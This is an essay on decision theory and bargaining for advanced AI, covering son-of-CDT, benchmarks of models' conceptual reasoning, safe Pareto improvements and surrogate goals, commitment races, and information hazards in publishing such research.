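Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and they object to CDT because it doesn't. But more than one theory can pass this test. Yudkowsky describes son-of-CDT as consistent under reflection. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist when the agent could modify itself, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. Persistence is reassuring only if the designers chose the property well, because the AI won't fix a bad choice that persists.

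### An opponent who insists on $9.99

In 2018, the AI researcher Michael Cohen asked on Facebook why anyone expected an aligned superintelligence to fail because it followed causal decision theory (CDT). He put its chance of success above 99%. He accepted that it would soon stop following CDT, but he trusted whatever it chose to become.

Yudkowsky agreed that developers could plausibly get away with using a CDT agent for a limited task, as long as it thought only about nearby matters and couldn't freely modify itself. In more ambitious projects, he expected agents with a logical decision theory to take nearly everything from a CDT agent. His example was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If a CDT proposer knows that the responder will refuse any offer below $9.99, it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

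Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could foresee this and replace itself with something unexploitable before any such opponent existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the agent would expect the opponent to ignore the replacement and still insist on $9.99.

Suppose the CDT agent can build either a firm successor, which never offers more than $5, or a yielding one, which offers $9.99 if it has to. The opponent will either accept $5 or insist on $9.99, and the agent assigns probability p to the opponent insisting. A firm successor gets $5 × (1 − p) on average. A yielding successor gets the same plus $0.01 × p, so the agent builds the yielding one. An opponent that foresees this will insist on $9.99, but it would have accepted $5 if it had foreseen a firm successor. The agent therefore ends up with $0.01 instead of $5. It loses a million dollars in Newcomb's problem in much the same way, by choosing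 to take an extra $1,000.

This calculation assumes that p is the same for both successors. If the opponent inspects the successor before deciding what to demand, the agent's choice causally affects the demand, so the agent builds the firm successor. The disagreement is therefore about whether a future opponent would respond to the successor it meets or to the reasoning of the agent that built it.

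Cohen doubted that an opponent could define the group it meant to exploit. If the opponent counted every agent created after the first CDT agent, it would have to count almost everyone, since some human has already followed CDT. If it treated any kind of new agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. Yudkowsky replied that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents tend to build, so it is as well defined as CDT. Cohen still thought son-of-CDT could be "literally anything", depending on which adversaries its builder expected. Linda Linsefors pointed out that the opponent would need to know the successor's history, which the successor might be able to hide.

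These objections are persuasive when the opponent arrives later and has to rely on what it can observe. They are weaker when the opponent already has a copy of the original agent, and they don't apply to opponents that have no causal contact with the agent. Nobody in the discussion offered a formal model, so the example shows how the flaw could survive but not how often it would.

Cohen also argued that the first superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage and stop anyone from building a rival, so it would never meet the opponent and its decision theory wouldn't matter. He admitted that falling back on this argument would concede a good deal. The argument depends on one AI getting far ahead of the rest, which is hard to take for granted while several companies are training comparable systems.

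Yudkowsky thought that even developers who build a CDT agent need to understand the alternatives, so that they know how to restrict its thinking. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting algorithm. He would trust someone who chose a simple algorithm after understanding a complicated one, but not someone who chose it because they couldn't understand anything more complicated. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said it would be fine if correct reasoning arose in an AI by accident, but he valued the research because the odd advice that CDT and EDT give reveals gaps in people's understanding of decision-making. Developers need both kinds of understanding before they build the AI, so they can't rely on what it discovers later.

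### Whether capable minds would agree

The question came up again in a 2026 LessWrong discussion, where a user asked why the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had thought that people must solve decision theory before building a self-improving AI. The user argued that such an AI would look for faulty components in itself and replace them, and asked why it wouldn't notice, as human researchers had, that its decision theory made it exploitable.

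One participant answered that decision theories are more like values than beliefs about facts. An AI with mistaken beliefs about physics will correct them as evidence comes in, but becoming more intelligent gives it no reason to adopt someone else's values. Similarly, CDT agents and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agents. The participant suggested that developers could instead build AIs that avoid acting on decision theories people might reject on reflection, and that help people sort out their own views.

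Another participant found this extremely unlikely, and asked whether greater intelligence didn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their copies. Others replied that CDT agents would come to cooperate, but only with copies that their commitment could causally affect. The second participant then made the weaker claim that decision theories might converge under conditions similar to those under which beliefs do. For example, two people with different opinions about a coin will come to agree after enough tosses, unless one of them was certain from the start that the coin was fair. The participant guessed that all actual minds would end up in one group, but wasn't confident of it.

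The argument about son-of-CDT assumes an AI that explicitly maximises a formal goal. Language models acquire a mix of tendencies from training, so they may not start out as CDT agents. More capable models tend to agree more with EDT. This is some evidence for convergence, but the models learned from much the same literature, so they may not have reached that view independently.

One reader of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* suggested that commercial pressure might also push AI towards better decision theories, because companies want their systems to work well together. Another replied that son-of-CDT would meet a company's needs. A third thought that training models to cooperate with their copies would probably push them towards EDT, FDT or UDT, because those are the main alternatives that models already associate with cooperating. But models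 probably know these theories largely because people published them. If AI systems converge by choosing among the theories in their training text, that doesn't show they would have found the result without the published research.

Dai worried less about an AI settling on CDT or son-of-CDT than about it doing bad philosophy and going wrong in a subtler way. For example, while working out how to bargain, it might simulate another agent for too long, which would give that agent a reason to commit to a deal in its own favour. In 2019, he had suggested that an AI should put superhuman amounts of computation into philosophy before anything else, including any particular decision theory. Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view in 2012. He doubted that people could know a program would answer a philosophical question correctly when they had no idea how to answer it themselves. He thought that if they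 did know a reliable procedure, they could probably get the answer with little computing power.

### Attitudes that judge themselves

In 2025, DiGiovanni gave a more general reason to doubt that AI will repair its own decision theory. He argued that some concepts, such as decision theory and the standards for rational belief, help define what a catastrophic mistake is, yet nobody can objectively verify which view of them is correct. An AI that reflects on such a concept has to rely on the attitudes it already has. If people hand these questions over to an AI with bad attitudes, its successors may inherit those attitudes.

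DiGiovanni imagines two copies of an extremely capable, aligned AI deciding whether to trade with distant superintelligences. One copy defends its principles by saying they have worked so far. The other objects that principles determine what counts as working. They turn to their developers' records, hoping to idealise the developers' views, but get stuck on what "idealise" means.

Newcomb's problem shows why evidence may not change which decision theory an AI uses. Suppose an AI watches 1,000 rounds in which one-boxers end up far richer than two-boxers. An EDT agent would see this as a reason to take one box, while a CDT agent would see that every one-boxer left $1,000 behind. Both expected this result, so another million rounds wouldn't change either agent's mind.

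Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the better theory is the one that earns more. They find it absurd that anyone should have to hide textbooks from loved ones to keep them from adopting the correct theory and doing worse. This is a good argument for a designer who is choosing a theory in advance. But a CDT agent can also accept it as a reason to rewrite itself and still end up with son-of-CDT.

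CLR's research agenda assumes that attitudes towards decision theory "aren't self-correcting", a claim for which DiGiovanni cites Cooper and co-authors. He asks how far the bargaining behaviour of future AIs might therefore depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans. The Kimi experiment fits the claim, because Kimi's attitudes shifted despite its understanding of the theories. After training had pushed it towards CDT, it still answered just under 90% of the benchmark's capability questions correctly, compared with the 40% that Epoch AI gives for random guessing.

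One reader of that experiment wondered what would happen if someone told Kimi how training had changed its views. Kimi might treat the training as an illegitimate influence and return to its earlier views, which would be evidence that AIs can correct at least the distortions they know about. People also change their minds about decision theory when they meet new arguments, as Dai did about UDT. DiGiovanni's argument doesn't rule out such improvement in AIs, but it implies that greater ability won't guarantee it.

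### What AI can work out now

AI can already prove major theorems in mathematics, where people and programs can check every step. It could plausibly also prove a theorem about a precisely defined updateless agent.

Much of decision theory is harder to check. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody has access to a verified answer or an accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. It gives the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers, as an example of a question that isn't conceptual. A single paper can raise both a mathematical question, such as whether a set of axioms is consistent, and a conceptual one, such as which outcome of a game is fair. A reviewer should therefore ask separately whether AI would prove a paper's theorems and whether it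 would think of the definitions and see why they matter.

Cooper and colleagues tested models by asking them to judge objections to short arguments. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this fails because the premise is only about what Dahlia believes. Three experts rated the objection's strength between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better objection is that the moral claim comes in with the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true.

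Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into one score: judging arguments counts for 60%, logical consistency for 20%, and the capability questions about decision theory for 20%. Random guessing scores 0, and the paper puts the practical ceiling at about 91 because even experts' ratings are noisy. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly.

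Models can already answer nearly all the benchmark's questions about what the known theories imply, but they are still some way behind in weighing contested arguments. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that the argument-judging test would begin to saturate around August 2027, and companies have released stronger models since then. The collection of arguments isn't public, as Epoch AI notes, so models are unlikely to have memorised the ratings. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, and a model could match her judgement without being able to think of a good new argument, an ability the index doesn't yet measure.

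CLR's experience is closer to actual research. In April 2026, it reported that models were "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, though they helped with some tasks. This was an informal impression from before the index appeared, and CLR expected that the range of tasks models could help with might grow quickly. CLR is building a benchmark, and in one proposed task, models would try to reproduce results that CLR knows but hasn't published.

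A reviewer could try something similar with a single paper by giving the best available models the paper's question but not its answer. If the models find the result easily, publishing the paper adds little to what others could get by asking the models. If they succeed only after several hints, the hints show what publication would contribute. A failure is informative only for a short time, because next year's models may succeed.

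### Finding a result too late

Even an AI that is certain to find a result may find it too late. Suppose an AI will work out a safeguard within 24 months and is equally likely to do so in any of them. A developer will make an irreversible bargaining commitment at the end of the sixth month. The chance that the AI finds the safeguard in time is 6/24, or 25%. Publishing the safeguard now would help in the other 75% of cases, if the developer read and used it. For a dangerous technique with the same timetable, publication would give anyone who might use it to make threats about a year's head start on average. The harm would depend on what they could threaten during that year.

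DiGiovanni gives an example of a discovery that comes too late. Alice is so worried about conflict with Bob that she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She hasn't yet thought of Yudkowsky's policy, which is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the person offering does better by making a fair offer. If they are dividing $10 and Bob knows about her commitment, he offers $2.01. If she had used the policy instead, his best offer would have been $5. Discovering the policy the next day doesn't get her the better offer.

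An AI may also lack permission to use what it has found. CLR thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that AIs or people might rule them out first by mistake. DiGiovanni describes developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could never adopt one, even if it understood why it should. He adds that AIs might keep the option open but still not use it before conflicts break out.

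The order in which AI gains its abilities therefore matters more than whether it eventually gains them all. Cooper and colleagues think that success in reducing AI risks depends largely on how early AI can do the necessary work relative to when it acquires dangerous capabilities. They also note that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can check by experiment or proof. People can largely check the work of writing a program that locks in a demand and proving to others what it will do, but not the judgment that the demand is wise. AI systems may therefore learn to bind themselves before they can judge which commitments to make, and during that period they would depend most on what people had already worked out.

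## Choosing research that makes conflict less likely or less costly

Someone who wants to help AI systems through that period can choose which kinds of commitment to work on. CLR's policy is to advance commitments that help agents cooperate ahead of those that help them lock in demands. Under this policy, a researcher would study how two parties with incompatible ultimatums could limit the damage, rather than develop a new way to make ultimatums irrevocable.

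CLR's main candidates are safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni, who leads the work, argues that they are unusually robust because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair and can keep making the same demands. A method that changed an AI's demands could cause more fights if it raised them, or make the AI easier to exploit if it lowered them.

### What makes an improvement safe

The parties in the 60/40 game could prevent a fight by agreeing beforehand to an even split. But if each is confident that the other will hold back, each expects to get 60 by committing, and neither will settle for 50. A party might also pretend to expect 60 in the hope of a better offer. Computer scientist Nathaniel Sauerberg addressed both obstacles in the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar *Safe Pareto Improvements* in March 2026.

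In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a solution that doesn't require anyone to predict how the bargaining would go. They consider people who send representatives to play a game for them and who assume two things about those representatives. First, a representative never picks an option if another would be better whatever the other side does. Second, representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of each player's payoffs. The people then look for a second game that the representatives would play like the original, but in which every outcome is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome in the original. If they find one, they can have their representatives play it instead, without knowing how either game would turn out.

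DiGiovanni uses a more general definition. Let **p** be the list of programs that determine how the parties will bargain, and let f be a change to those programs. The change is an SPI if, for every **p** in some specified set, every party does at least as well under f(**p**) as under **p**. The improvement is safe because it holds whichever programs in the set the parties would have used.

Simulated conflict is a simple example. The parties bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they can't agree, they simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting. This is a type of renegotiation, in which each party keeps its original program and adds instructions for what to do if bargaining fails.

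In CLR's main example of renegotiation, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor, and each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands a 50% share of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

Suppose each AI now adds a renegotiation clause that takes effect only if the other has one too. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, but when they fail to agree, each proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they do this. The result is still a violent struggle, but both prefer it to doomsday, and neither had to change its mind about what it deserved. If the proposals hadn't matched, the device would have gone off as before.

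### Moving threats onto something harmless

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for dealing with threats. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get her way. If the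 agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business suffers no harm.

The payoffs used earlier for ordinary threats show how much a surrogate goal could reduce a target's losses. A target that concedes loses 40, which the threatener gains. When the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 10. If the target concedes 30% of the time, it loses an average of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82 per threat, and the threatener gains 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10 = 5. If the threatener aims at the surrogate goal instead, and still loses 10 when it carries out the threat, its average gain is still 5, but the target loses only 0.3 × 40 = 12.

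If the threatener would lose the same amount by carrying out either threat, it has no reason to choose the surrogate. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that a threat that takes slightly less to carry out has the same effect. If the threatener would lose 9 instead of 10 by carrying out the surrogate threat, it gains 5.7 and will prefer that threat. The smaller loss also makes threats a little more attractive in general, since they are now worth making when the target concedes more than about 18% of the time, down from 20%.

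A misjudged discount can harm the target. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. Suppose a target concedes only 10% of the time, and a threatener would lose 5 on average by making the original threat, so it leaves the target alone. If the threatener turns out to lose only 2 when it carries out the surrogate threat, it gains 2.2 on average by making that threat and has a reason to start. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) describes this as a worse bargaining position for the target. If the threatener would instead lose more by carrying out the surrogate threat than the original, it will ignore the surrogate goal.

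Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat threats against a surrogate goal like ordinary threats. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn its own money. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

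Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt didn't work well. Retraining the model on examples worked much better, and so did using three separate prompts. With the separate prompts, the model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version, which didn't mention surrogate goals. The separation matters because a model that knows burning the money won't hurt its user may be less willing to give in.

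The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for the retrained models. An agent with large side effects might waste its owner's resources preventing money from burning when there is no threat.

These results show that the method is feasible in simple cases, but the experiments used old models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real target might answer negative advertisements with a positive campaign, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. The experiments measured only how the target responded, but for a surrogate goal to work, Alice must also believe that Bob's agent cares about the money she might burn.

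### Cheaper fights and bolder demands

An improvement that is safe for any fixed way of bargaining can still backfire by encouraging bolder demands, as milder fights do in the 60/40 game. Suppose an SPI raises each party's payoff from a fight from 0 to 30. If each party still commits 20% of the time, they fight in 4% of cases, and each party's average payoff rises by 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, from 48 to 49.2.

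But if both parties respond to the new payoffs, then each commits 50% of the time, they fight in 25% of cases, and the average falls to 45. The improvement helps only if each party commits less than about 32% of the time.

| What each party gets from a fight | Average if each still commits 20% of the time | Average if the parties respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 30 | 49.2 | 45 |
| 40 | 49.6 | 40 |
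| 45 | 49.8 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

In this game, making conflict much less destructive can be worse than leaving it unchanged. Once a fight is worth 40 or more to each party, both always commit, so each gets the value of a fight. This is an improvement only if that value exceeds the original average of 48. A simulated war that destroys nothing and gives each side an even chance of winning everything is worth 50 on average, so it would do no harm even if it happened every time.

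DiGiovanni cites Kovarik's objection that it is unrealistic to expect people to bargain as though SPIs didn't exist. In Kovarik's example, bandits demand goods from a merchant's caravan. If the bandits are armed, the merchant and the bandits each get 3 when the caravan gives in and each lose 2 when it resists. Suppose the bandits agree to come unarmed, and the caravan agrees to treat them as if they were armed. Each side then gets 4 if the caravan gives in, but if it resists, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits lose 1. A merchant who knows about the arrangement does better by telling the caravan to resist, and bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons.

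The merchant may not intend to exploit the bandits. If merchants with stubborn caravans make more money and others copy them, resistance will spread anyway.

Oesterheld replied that he and others who work on SPIs already knew that the parties must keep their behaviour fixed, and that in some settings they could. For example, two people could send lawyers to bargain for them and pay each lawyer according to the payoffs of the modified game. The lawyers would then take a mock conflict seriously even if their clients didn't. But a client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld has acknowledged that a similar problem arises with AI, since someone who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years might make different decisions in the meantime, including about how to train the AI.

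### Two conditions on the parties' demands

A party has good reason to ask for assurances before it accepts an SPI. Suppose A and B adopt the SPI that makes a fight worth 30 to each, and B still commits 20% of the time. A now averages 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 by committing and 48 by holding back, so A always commits. B's average falls to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 38, which is 10 less than without the SPI.

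DiGiovanni considers two conditions that B might impose, which can have very different effects. A satisfies *participation independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if B hadn't taken part in the SPI. A satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that B wouldn't take part.

Suppose A and B choose their strategies at the same time. Each expects the other to use the SPI, so each commits 50% of the time. A's choice satisfies participation independence because A can't see whether B is taking part. B also loses nothing by taking part, since it can get 45 either way. But each would have averaged 48 if nobody had thought of the SPI.

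Foreknowledge independence rules this out. If A had known that B would refuse, A would have been playing the original game and committed only 20% of the time. If both parties keep to that rate, they average 49.2.

DiGiovanni notes that foreknowledge independence also protects parties that don't use SPIs, because an AI that satisfies it won't make conflict with them more likely. Without this condition, A might commit 50% of the time instead of 20% because it expects B to use the SPI. If B doesn't use it and commits 20% of the time, they have a fully destructive fight in 10% of cases instead of 4%.

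It is still unclear whether SPIs need to satisfy foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni says the precise argument for it is less clear than the argument for participation independence. Foreknowledge independence may also be harder to achieve. In the example, if one party kept to the 20% rate, the other could raise its average from 49.2 to 54 by secretly committing every time. A developer might also make an AI more aggressive without realising that the prospect of an SPI had influenced the decision.

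Surrogate goals may work better if an AI adopts them before it sets its demands. The AI will then care about threats to the surrogate goal and won't want its demands to provoke them, whereas an agent that sets its demands first has no reason to avoid provoking such threats. A finding that foreknowledge independence is necessary would therefore give developers a reason to introduce surrogate goals before any other bargaining commitments.

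### Whether each party would choose to take part

Even if both parties would benefit from a safe Pareto improvement, each must want to use it given what it believes about the other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) proved in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that parties always prefer to use renegotiation if their beliefs meet certain conditions.

They also addressed the selection problem, which arises when both parties want an SPI but disagree about which one. After a failed negotiation, for example, A might propose a simulated war while B proposes drawing lots. In their solution, each party offers a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. A party limits its set to outcomes that are no better for the other side than conceding would have been, so that neither gains by forcing a conflict. Each party then gets at least the lowest payoff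 it could have in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither can gain without the other losing. They proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more.

In the 60/40 game, the guarantee would be 40, which is what a party gets by giving way. If each party still commits 20% of the time, the guarantee raises the average payoff to 49.6. But if they respond to the lower risk, both always commit and each gets only 40. The guarantee therefore helps only if something keeps the parties from committing more often.

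The proof relies on three assumptions that CLR wants to relax or understand better.

- The parties commit without seeing each other's choices. CLR has unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this, but hasn't checked it precisely.
- A party that refuses to use SPIs won't bargain harder against those that do. The reason is that a party can offer a fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder against it, so an opponent that did so would lose the fallback. But an opponent might look only at whether the other side uses SPIs at all, and ignore the details of the offer.
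- Each party can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Surrogate goals might make this unnecessary if it is enough to verify that an AI's goals have changed.

One of the paper's algorithms is also open to exploitation because it offers the fallback unconditionally. DiGiovanni expects that a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't confirmed it.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) presents a broader framework that doesn't assume parties commit simultaneously. In this framework, an AI can bind itself in stages, perhaps adopting a surrogate goal first and a complete bargaining program later. It can also refuse to receive information, so that a rival gains nothing by committing early. Unlike the calculations for the 60/40 game, the framework doesn't assume that the parties judge each other correctly. The commitment rates in those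 calculations therefore show the direction of the incentives, but they aren't forecasts of what AIs would do.

Oesterheld has also pointed out what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. Showing that an SPI is better than a party's default strategy doesn't show that it is better than every other strategy. In the earlier example, a surrogate goal reduced the target's average loss from 82 to 12 per threat. But the target could instead have removed its agent's concern about the threatened harm, so that the agent never gave in. This would reduce the loss to zero if threateners adapt to their targets, but the loss could be much larger if they make threats unconditionally.

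One way to close the gap is to find an SPI that improves on every strategy a party might have started with, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé tried to do. Another is for the agent to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding on any other commitments.

### Improvements that leave incentives unchanged

In the 60/40 game, the parties become more aggressive because the improvement raises the payoff of a fight and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for improvements that change all the payoffs together, so that nobody has a reason to behave differently. The players commit to acting on the outcome of a token game in a particular way, then play that game, in which moves have no direct effects.

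The game of chicken illustrates this. If both drivers dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Player 2 can also concede, in which case Player 1 gets 8 and Player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would never choose this because swerving is always better, but the total of 8 is higher than the total of 6 from any other safe outcome.

The token game uses this spare value. When Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves in the token game, Player 2 actually concedes and Player 1 pays 3 in compensation, leaving Player 1 with 5 and Player 2 with 3. When both dare, they toss a weighted coin that makes them actually crash five times in 12 and otherwise swerve, for an average loss of 2 each. Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so the same risks are worth taking in both games. The players should therefore behave as before,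 and neither can end up with less than in the matching outcome of the original game.

The 60/40 game has no spare value, since the parties already share all 100 whenever they don't fight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results imply that payments between the parties can't produce this type of improvement here. But the parties could create a contract that pays its holder 100 if both commit in the token game and nothing otherwise, sell it to an outsider at a fixed price, and divide the proceeds.

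If both parties commit, they don't fight but give the contract's holder the whole 100. This leaves them with nothing from the negotiation, just as if they had fought, so each has the same reason to be cautious. A buyer who expects this to happen 4% of the time would pay up to 4 for the contract, which is 2 to each party. At that price, each party's average rises from 48 to 50, which is what they would get by always dividing the resource peacefully.

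The buyer profits when both parties commit, so it must not be able to influence them. The parties must not make other commitments before the sale, because doing so could make a clash more likely and raise the price. They also must not learn the price until they have played, since it could reveal how the buyer expects them to behave. The scheme also requires something that keeps its value when the parties transfer it. Money would work, but influence over a successor's values might not.

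Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several types of SPI on random two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. SPIs were substantially more common and more valuable when players could make payments in token games than with earlier methods. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an SPI, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. Real negotiations may have little in common with random games, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often AIs could use them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026), the same researchers showed that for some kinds of commitment, even deciding whether an SPI exists can be computationally hard.

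### Commitments that allow second thoughts

Other research aims to make hasty commitments easier to correct. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, considers an agent that commits to a policy before it has thought of every relevant possibility. When the agent later thinks of a new possibility, it adds that possibility to its prior and uses the revised prior to reconsider its policy. It doesn't revise its prior merely because it learns which of the possibilities it already knew about is true.

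Suppose an agent has committed to paying Omega in counterfactual mugging, a policy with an expected value of $4,950. It still pays after learning that the coin landed tails, because it already knew this could happen. Then it thinks for the first time of No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay. If its revised prior treats Omega and No-mega as equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000, so it stops paying. Similarly, an AI that had never heard of SPIs when it committed to a demand might be able to adopt one later.

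This flexibility would be valuable if early AIs commit in a hurry. But designers would need a reliable way to distinguish a new possibility from new evidence about an old one. Otherwise, an adversary could talk the agent out of a commitment to resist threats by presenting it with a supposedly new idea.

Another proposal would delay when commitments become binding. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing the 60/40 game with a delay of one minute. Alice announces that she is committing to 60, and Bob announces the same a second later, before he has seen her announcement. Each can withdraw until the minute is up. They submit their final decisions in a coded form that nobody can read until after the deadline.

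Bob announced second, so the rules let him make his decision depend on Alice's, but not the reverse. He can therefore choose to withdraw if she stands firm. When they reveal their decisions, Alice has stood firm, so Bob withdraws and takes 40. The two parties never fight and average 50 each if both always announce a commitment, each is equally likely to be first, and the second always withdraws.

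The code prevents a second race, in which both parties would hurry to prove that they won't withdraw. Anyone who learns a decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment, so it would be risky for Alice to reveal hers early. The delay also gives the parties time to discover that their commitments conflict, which may not be obvious in a complicated negotiation.

However, nothing forces Bob to withdraw. He might refuse because he hopes Alice will back down, or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. The parties also need a shared system for recording commitments, and binding commitments must be hard to make anywhere else. An AI that can bind itself convincingly by editing its own code could bypass the system. The proposal therefore seems most promising where an institution or computer network already enforces agreements and could add the delay to its rules.

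### Testing whether models would rule out SPIs

In its 2026 agenda, CLR plans to look for mistakes that could prevent AIs from using SPIs later. Some planned tests concern behaviour, such as whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment that rules out an SPI, or fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. Others concern reasoning, such as whether a model rejects an SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives, or fails to look for alternatives before a major commitment despite having enough time and suitable tools.

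The researchers plan to start with simple conversations and move on to more realistic negotiations in which models instruct other AI agents. They also want to find out whether models do better when given material about SPIs. CLR focuses on clear mistakes because trying to change how models bargain in general could have harmful side effects. It thinks these mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes situations, and acknowledges that results from current models may not apply to future ones.

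The agenda also includes theoretical work on the independence conditions and a possible checklist of decisions that could accidentally rule out SPIs. CLR hopes to persuade AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. For example, a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values could add a narrow exception for surrogate goals.

CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported some progress on each part of the agenda. CLR had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and was still building its benchmark. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* introduced a guide to further tests, with a rough account of which mistakes are clear enough to count.

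The update also said that very limited capacity was holding the work back. Only one of the eight fellows in CLR's summer research programme was working on SPIs, and CLR had scheduled a four-week online course for August, partly to find people to hire. A new researcher could therefore make a real difference, perhaps by working out whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. Someone who prefers experiments could extend Oesterheld and colleagues' tests by letting one model choose which threats to make against another that has a surrogate goal, and checking whether the threats shift to that goal.

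## Deciding what to publish

A researcher who studies commitment or bargaining may find a result that would help AIs avoid conflict but also help them win it. The researcher then has to decide who should see the result. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, catalogues many ways in which true information can do harm.

### How true information can do harm

Some information is dangerous because it is detailed. One of Bostrom's examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The closest equivalent in decision theory may be a measurement of how often a particular AI system gives in to threats. A general idea can also be dangerous, because a capable reader can fill in the details, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps an adversary. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can make it more dangerous too, because an adversary with many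 ways to do harm learns from the defenders' worries which ones to try.

Learning something can also weaken the learner's ability to commit, which Bostrom calls a commitment hazard. In the 60/40 game, a party that learns the other has committed will accept 40, so it might have done better not to find out. DiGiovanni suggested in 2025 that this could be a reason for people not to learn more about the details of acausal trade. If he is right, a paper about what distant agents are likely to demand could weaken its readers' bargaining position even if no adversary saw it.

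Bostrom set out only to list possible harms of information. He didn't estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against its benefits, so his paper doesn't show that decision theory research is dangerous. He thinks that in many cases "the best response is no response". When some response is necessary, people can keep the information secret, put less effort into discovering it, present it in a safer way, or, if the danger comes from knowing only part of the information, provide the rest.

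Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and study it harder. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, tried to ban it.

### A theory withheld as a test

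Researchers have kept decision theory work private for several reasons, most of which had little to do with threats or commitment races. Yudkowsky, for example, delayed publishing timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. According to Dai, he wanted to test whether other people were good enough at this kind of research to find the theory themselves. He dropped hints on LessWrong and asked staff at the Singularity Institute to work out what he had found. Nobody came close until Dai posted UDT, which combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with Dai's own ideas and others from LessWrong discussions.

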